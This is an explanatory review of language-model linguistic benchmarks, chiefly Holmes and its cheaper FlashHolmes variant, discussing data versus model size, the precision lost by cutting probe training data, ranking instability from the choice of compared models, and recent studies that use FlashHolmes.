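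Models have more room to improve in languages other than English. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2026), Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues tested 42 models on subject-verb agreement in 101 languages, using more than 128,000 sentence pairs. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 86.9% and the 70-billion version 90.2%. The larger model was significantly better in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. In English, however, the two scored 99.4% and 99.0%, so a larger model could hardly do better.

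Training data could matter more than size in languages with little text online. Jumelet and colleagues also tested small models with at most 500 million parameters, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in one language. These beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 in 39 of 70 languages and lost to it in only 7. They also found that post-training, which includes instruction tuning, lowered accuracy, whereas in Holmes instruction tuning raised the average winning rate for morphology.

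### Size or data?

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested whether small models fail on some constructions because of their size or because their training data contains few examples. The table gives four models' average BLiMP scores and their scores on one difficult construction, in which "It's herself that Ann blamed" is acceptable and "It's herself that blamed Ann" is not.

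| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | BLiMP average | "Herself" construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 100 million | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 billion | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | Over 15 trillion | 83.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | Over 15 trillion | 84.2% | 49.6% |

Training GPT-2 on a hundred times more text raised its average score by 5.4 points, while enlarging Llama-3 from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its average by only 0.8. Neither change helped with the "herself" construction, on which even the largest model did no better than guessing.

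Renduchintala and Bhatia then took the nine constructions on which the GPT-2 model trained on 100 million tokens scored below chance. For each one, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing 1% of the text with passages containing the construction. Scores improved on eight of the nine. On the "herself" construction, the small model reached 78.9%, well above the largest Llama-3 model's score. About 30 examples were enough to bring it to 72.3%. Adding the same amount of synthetic text without the target construction helped much less, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

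The added sentences followed the benchmark's templates, so the training was close to teaching to the test. The experiment shows that a small model can learn these patterns from a few examples, but not that it would apply the rule to sentences built differently. Performance did not improve on one construction and stayed below 50% on two others, so more examples may not fix every failure.

Better training also makes the size thresholds in Holmes a poor guide to newer models. In Weller and colleagues' tests, a 2025 decoder with 150 million parameters averaged 46.2% on ten general tasks, compared with 44.5% for Pythia with 410 million. Those tasks cover reasoning and knowledge more than grammar, but the results show that small models can improve without growing. The jump that Waldis and colleagues found in Pythia at 0.5 billion parameters may therefore come at a smaller size in a model trained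 on more or better text.

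## How does FlashHolmes cut the cost, and what does it lose?

FlashHolmes trains its probes on far fewer examples than Holmes does, which reportedly cuts computation to about 3% of the original. But a model's rank may differ by one or two places from its rank on the full benchmark.

The full benchmark takes a lot of computing time because the model has to process every text before any probe can be trained. Waldis and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about six GPU days (one graphics processor running for six days) to encode 70 million tokens, or roughly 230,000 pages. The probes take two more GPU days. That total may be acceptable for one finished model, but comparing 20 versions saved during training would take about 160 GPU days.

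### Which part of a benchmark can be cut?

The method comes from *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier IBM Research study with Choshen as last author. The study examined HELM, which could require more than $10,000 or 4,000 GPU hours per model. The team took the scores of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, each a dataset or a group of datasets, with about 65,000 examples in all. They used these scores to find out how much the results would change if HELM's designers had made other, equally reasonable choices.

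To imitate a different choice of scenarios, they drew 16 at random from the existing 16, allowing repeats, so some counted more than once and others dropped out. They did this 1,000 times, recalculating the results each time, and then did the same with the examples.

Their reliability measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), compares each redrawn result with the original on a scale where 1 means full agreement, and takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. If that interval ran from 0.80 to 0.97, DIoR would be 0.80.

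Redrawing the scenarios often changed the models' ranking, but redrawing the examples hardly did. With a tenth of the examples, the models ranked nearly the same as on the full benchmark, and with one four-hundredth they still fell into the same small groups. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to save computation by removing examples rather than whole datasets.

Even in the full HELM, models with adjacent ranks often switched places when the examples were resampled. For models two ranks apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average risk of a switch below 5%.

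They also built Flash-HELM, a version that uses less computation overall and more of it on better models. It first tests a model on 20 examples and stops if the model is clearly near the bottom of the ranking. Otherwise it moves on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all the examples. This cut computation by up to 200 times, with small changes in rank for seven models they had not used in their analysis. FlashHolmes is simpler and makes the same cuts for every model.

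### What FlashHolmes removes

FlashHolmes drops 18 datasets built on licensed texts and keeps 1/32 of the training instances in the remaining 190. Dropping the licensed material lets anyone run the benchmark without buying access to the texts. The code on the Holmes website runs either version with one command.

The HELM result supports this approach only indirectly. HELM's examples are test questions, so using fewer of them makes a score noisier but does not make the questions harder. FlashHolmes removes examples that the probe learns from. Holmes's default split of a 2,000-sentence dataset gives 1,400 sentences for training, of which FlashHolmes would keep about 44. A probe might learn a grammatical distinction from 1,400 examples but not from 44. FlashHolmes therefore favours models whose vectors make a distinction easy to learn from few examples, and its raw scores are not comparable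 with Holmes scores.

The reported saving is also larger than this cut can easily explain. Waldis and colleagues mention removing only training instances, but by default 30% of a dataset serves to select and test the probe. If FlashHolmes kept all of that, the share of text left to encode would be

$$\frac{0.70}{32} + 0.10 + 0.20 \approx 0.32$$

Encoding alone would then take 1.9 of the original eight days, or 24% of the full running time. Dropping the licensed datasets could reduce that to 3% only if they held nearly nine tenths of the text. FlashHolmes keeps 1/32 of the training data, or 3.1%. It is unclear from the paper whether FlashHolmes also shrinks the selection and test material or the 3% describes only the training data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the run would take about six hours in the first case and about two days in the second.

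### How far the ranking moves

Waldis and colleagues measured the loss as rank resolution, which is the largest change in a model's rank to expect, with 95% confidence, when switching from Holmes to the reduced version. The April 2024 first draft of *Holmes* gave slightly different values from the published paper.

| Training instances kept | Rank resolution, first draft | Rank resolution, published |
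|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1/32 (FlashHolmes) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1/512 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Both versions call the FlashHolmes figure of 1.5 a "rank-correlation", which must be a slip, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A rank resolution of 1.5 means a model ranked tenth on FlashHolmes would probably rank between eighth and twelfth on Holmes. FlashHolmes therefore cannot show which of two neighbouring models would rank higher on Holmes. Models three places apart could also change order if one moved up and the other down, though this is unlikely.

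Much of this uncertainty is present even with plenty of training data. Halving the data gives a resolution of 0.9, and cutting it another sixteenfold adds only 0.6. FlashHolmes's savings seem worth the lost precision for sorting models into strong, middling and weak.

The 1.5 figure may not include the effect of dropping the licensed datasets, because the published analysis varies only the amount of training data. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons on the 190 remaining datasets and 40% on the 18 licensed ones would have a win rate of 58.3% on all 208, so dropping the 18 would raise its rate by 1.7 points. If the 59 models' rates were spread evenly between 20% and 70%, adjacent models would be 0.9 points apart, and this model could gain about two places.

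Rank resolution also applies only to the overall ranking. A ranking for morphology uses at most 19 datasets, so chance errors are less likely to cancel out. A score for a single phenomenon may be based on one dataset and a few dozen training examples.

### Ranks depend on which models are compared

Another weakness of both Holmes and FlashHolmes is that adding or removing a model changes the other models' mean winning rates and can even reverse the order of two of them. Suppose models A, B and C rank in that order on three datasets and in the order B, C, A on two others. B's mean winning rate is 70% and A's is 60%, but if C is removed, A stays at 60% and B falls to 40%.

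| Model | Datasets 1–3 | Datasets 4–5 | Rate with C included | Rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B and C | Beats neither | 60% | 60% |
| B | Beats C | Beats A and C | 70% | 40% |
| C | Beats neither | Beats A | 20% | – |

B leads A by 70% to 60%, but if C, the weakest model, is removed, A leads by 60% to 40%, even though no score has changed. C loses to B on all five datasets and to A on only three, so including C adds two more wins to B's total than to A's.

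Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two models in HELM's results, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a smaller model, Cohere Medium, was in the comparison. They expect such cases to be common, because developers often release one model in several sizes. These versions tend to share strengths, so the largest beats the smaller ones on nearly every test, while a rival with different strengths beats them only on some. A developer could also raise a model's rank by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

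The 59 models in Holmes include several such families, including Pythia, T5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 with its four tuned versions. Each model is compared with 58 others, so adding one model can change the gap between two nearly tied models, A and B, by at most 1.7 points. Adding a family can change it more. If eight new models lost to A on 90% of the datasets and to B on 70%, A would gain 2.4 points on B.

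A small lead on the Holmes leaderboard may therefore reflect which other models are on it, and winning rates from before and after an update are not directly comparable. To choose between two models, a user can count the datasets on which each beats the other, since other models don't affect that count.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend against grouping datasets before averaging, because on HELM this raised the risk of neighbouring models at the top of the ranking swapping places from 14% to 22%. Holmes counts every dataset separately, as they recommend. It has far more datasets than HELM, which should make its ranking steadier, but 67 of them come from BLiMP and may favour the same models. Redrawing Holmes's datasets at random, as Perlitz and colleagues did with HELM's, would show how much its ranking depends on which datasets it includes.

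### Brain recordings and compressed models

The review by Graichen and colleagues counted only one study that used Holmes, against 29 that used BLiMP. Two papers from 2026 show what FlashHolmes makes possible.

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, asked whether models that encode more about language also predict brain activity better. They used brain scans of nine people listening to stories from a radio programme and gave the transcripts to models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then used linear regression to predict activity at each point in the brain from each model's vectors, and divided the accuracy by an estimate of how well other listeners' scans could predict the same activity.

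They also tested compressed models. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. FlashHolmes suits this kind of study because every compressed version needs its own evaluation.

The table compares the brain scores of six uncompressed models with their averages on the 14 FlashHolmes tasks that the paper lists as representative.

| Model | Parameters | Brain score | Average of 14 tasks |
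|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.76 |

In both families, the brain score is highest at 3 billion parameters, while the FlashHolmes average is highest in the largest model. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the two measures do not always rise together. Some of the difference may be due to the choice of layer, however, because the brain scores come from each model's best layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network, while FlashHolmes uses the last layer by default.

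Oota and colleagues also conclude that compression harms discourse, syntax and morphology while leaving prediction of brain activity largely intact. The evidence is weaker here. The largest drops come from one quantization method, GPTQ, which appears to lower the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a discourse task from 0.798 to 0.433. But all three of that model's GPTQ discourse scores are identical to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Seven of its other 11 GPTQ scores match, to three decimals, those of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed by another method. Some of these numbers are probably in the wrong column.

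The labels also differ from Holmes's. The two tasks listed under morphology measure the depth and length of phrases, which Holmes treats as syntax, so the claim about morphology is based on tests of sentence structure. Two agreement tasks listed under syntax belong to morphology in Holmes.

### An encoder that separates position from meaning

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) used FlashHolmes to test a new encoder design in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. Most encoders either mix information about a word's position and meaning in one vector or use position only while computing how words relate. Lequeu and colleagues gave each token 48 numbers for position and 720 for meaning. They trained the encoder to fill gaps in text using only the 720, so that the task would not push position information out of the other 48.

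They compared it with three ordinary encoders that had 720 numbers per token and the same training data. For FlashHolmes they added a fourth encoder with 768 numbers per token, because the new design has about 6% more parameters than the first three.

| Type | Three encoders with 720 | Encoder with 768 | Split encoder, 720 + 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Syntax | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
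| Semantics | 0.43–0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Reasoning | 0.46–0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Discourse | 0.32–0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The split encoder came first in every type except morphology and had the best score on 42 of 65 phenomena, including 12 ties. These are raw scores, so adding or removing a competitor would not change them.

The gains over the 768-number encoder are small, at 0.01 to 0.03. Lequeu and colleagues averaged five runs with different seeds, but if only the probes' seeds varied, as in Holmes, the results do not show how much retraining the encoders would change the scores. An encoder may also score higher on some tests just by recording word position. Holmes's syntax tests include predicting sentence length, which a probe could estimate from the average position of the words without any grammar.

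Vector length may also affect Holmes scores. Widening one ordinary encoder design from 720 to 768 numbers raised its morphology score from 0.58 to 0.63 and its syntax score from 0.71 to 0.73, but lowered its semantics score from 0.45 to 0.43. The wider encoder also has more parameters, so it may have learned more grammar. Even so, this 7% increase in width changed the morphology score more than the new design did.
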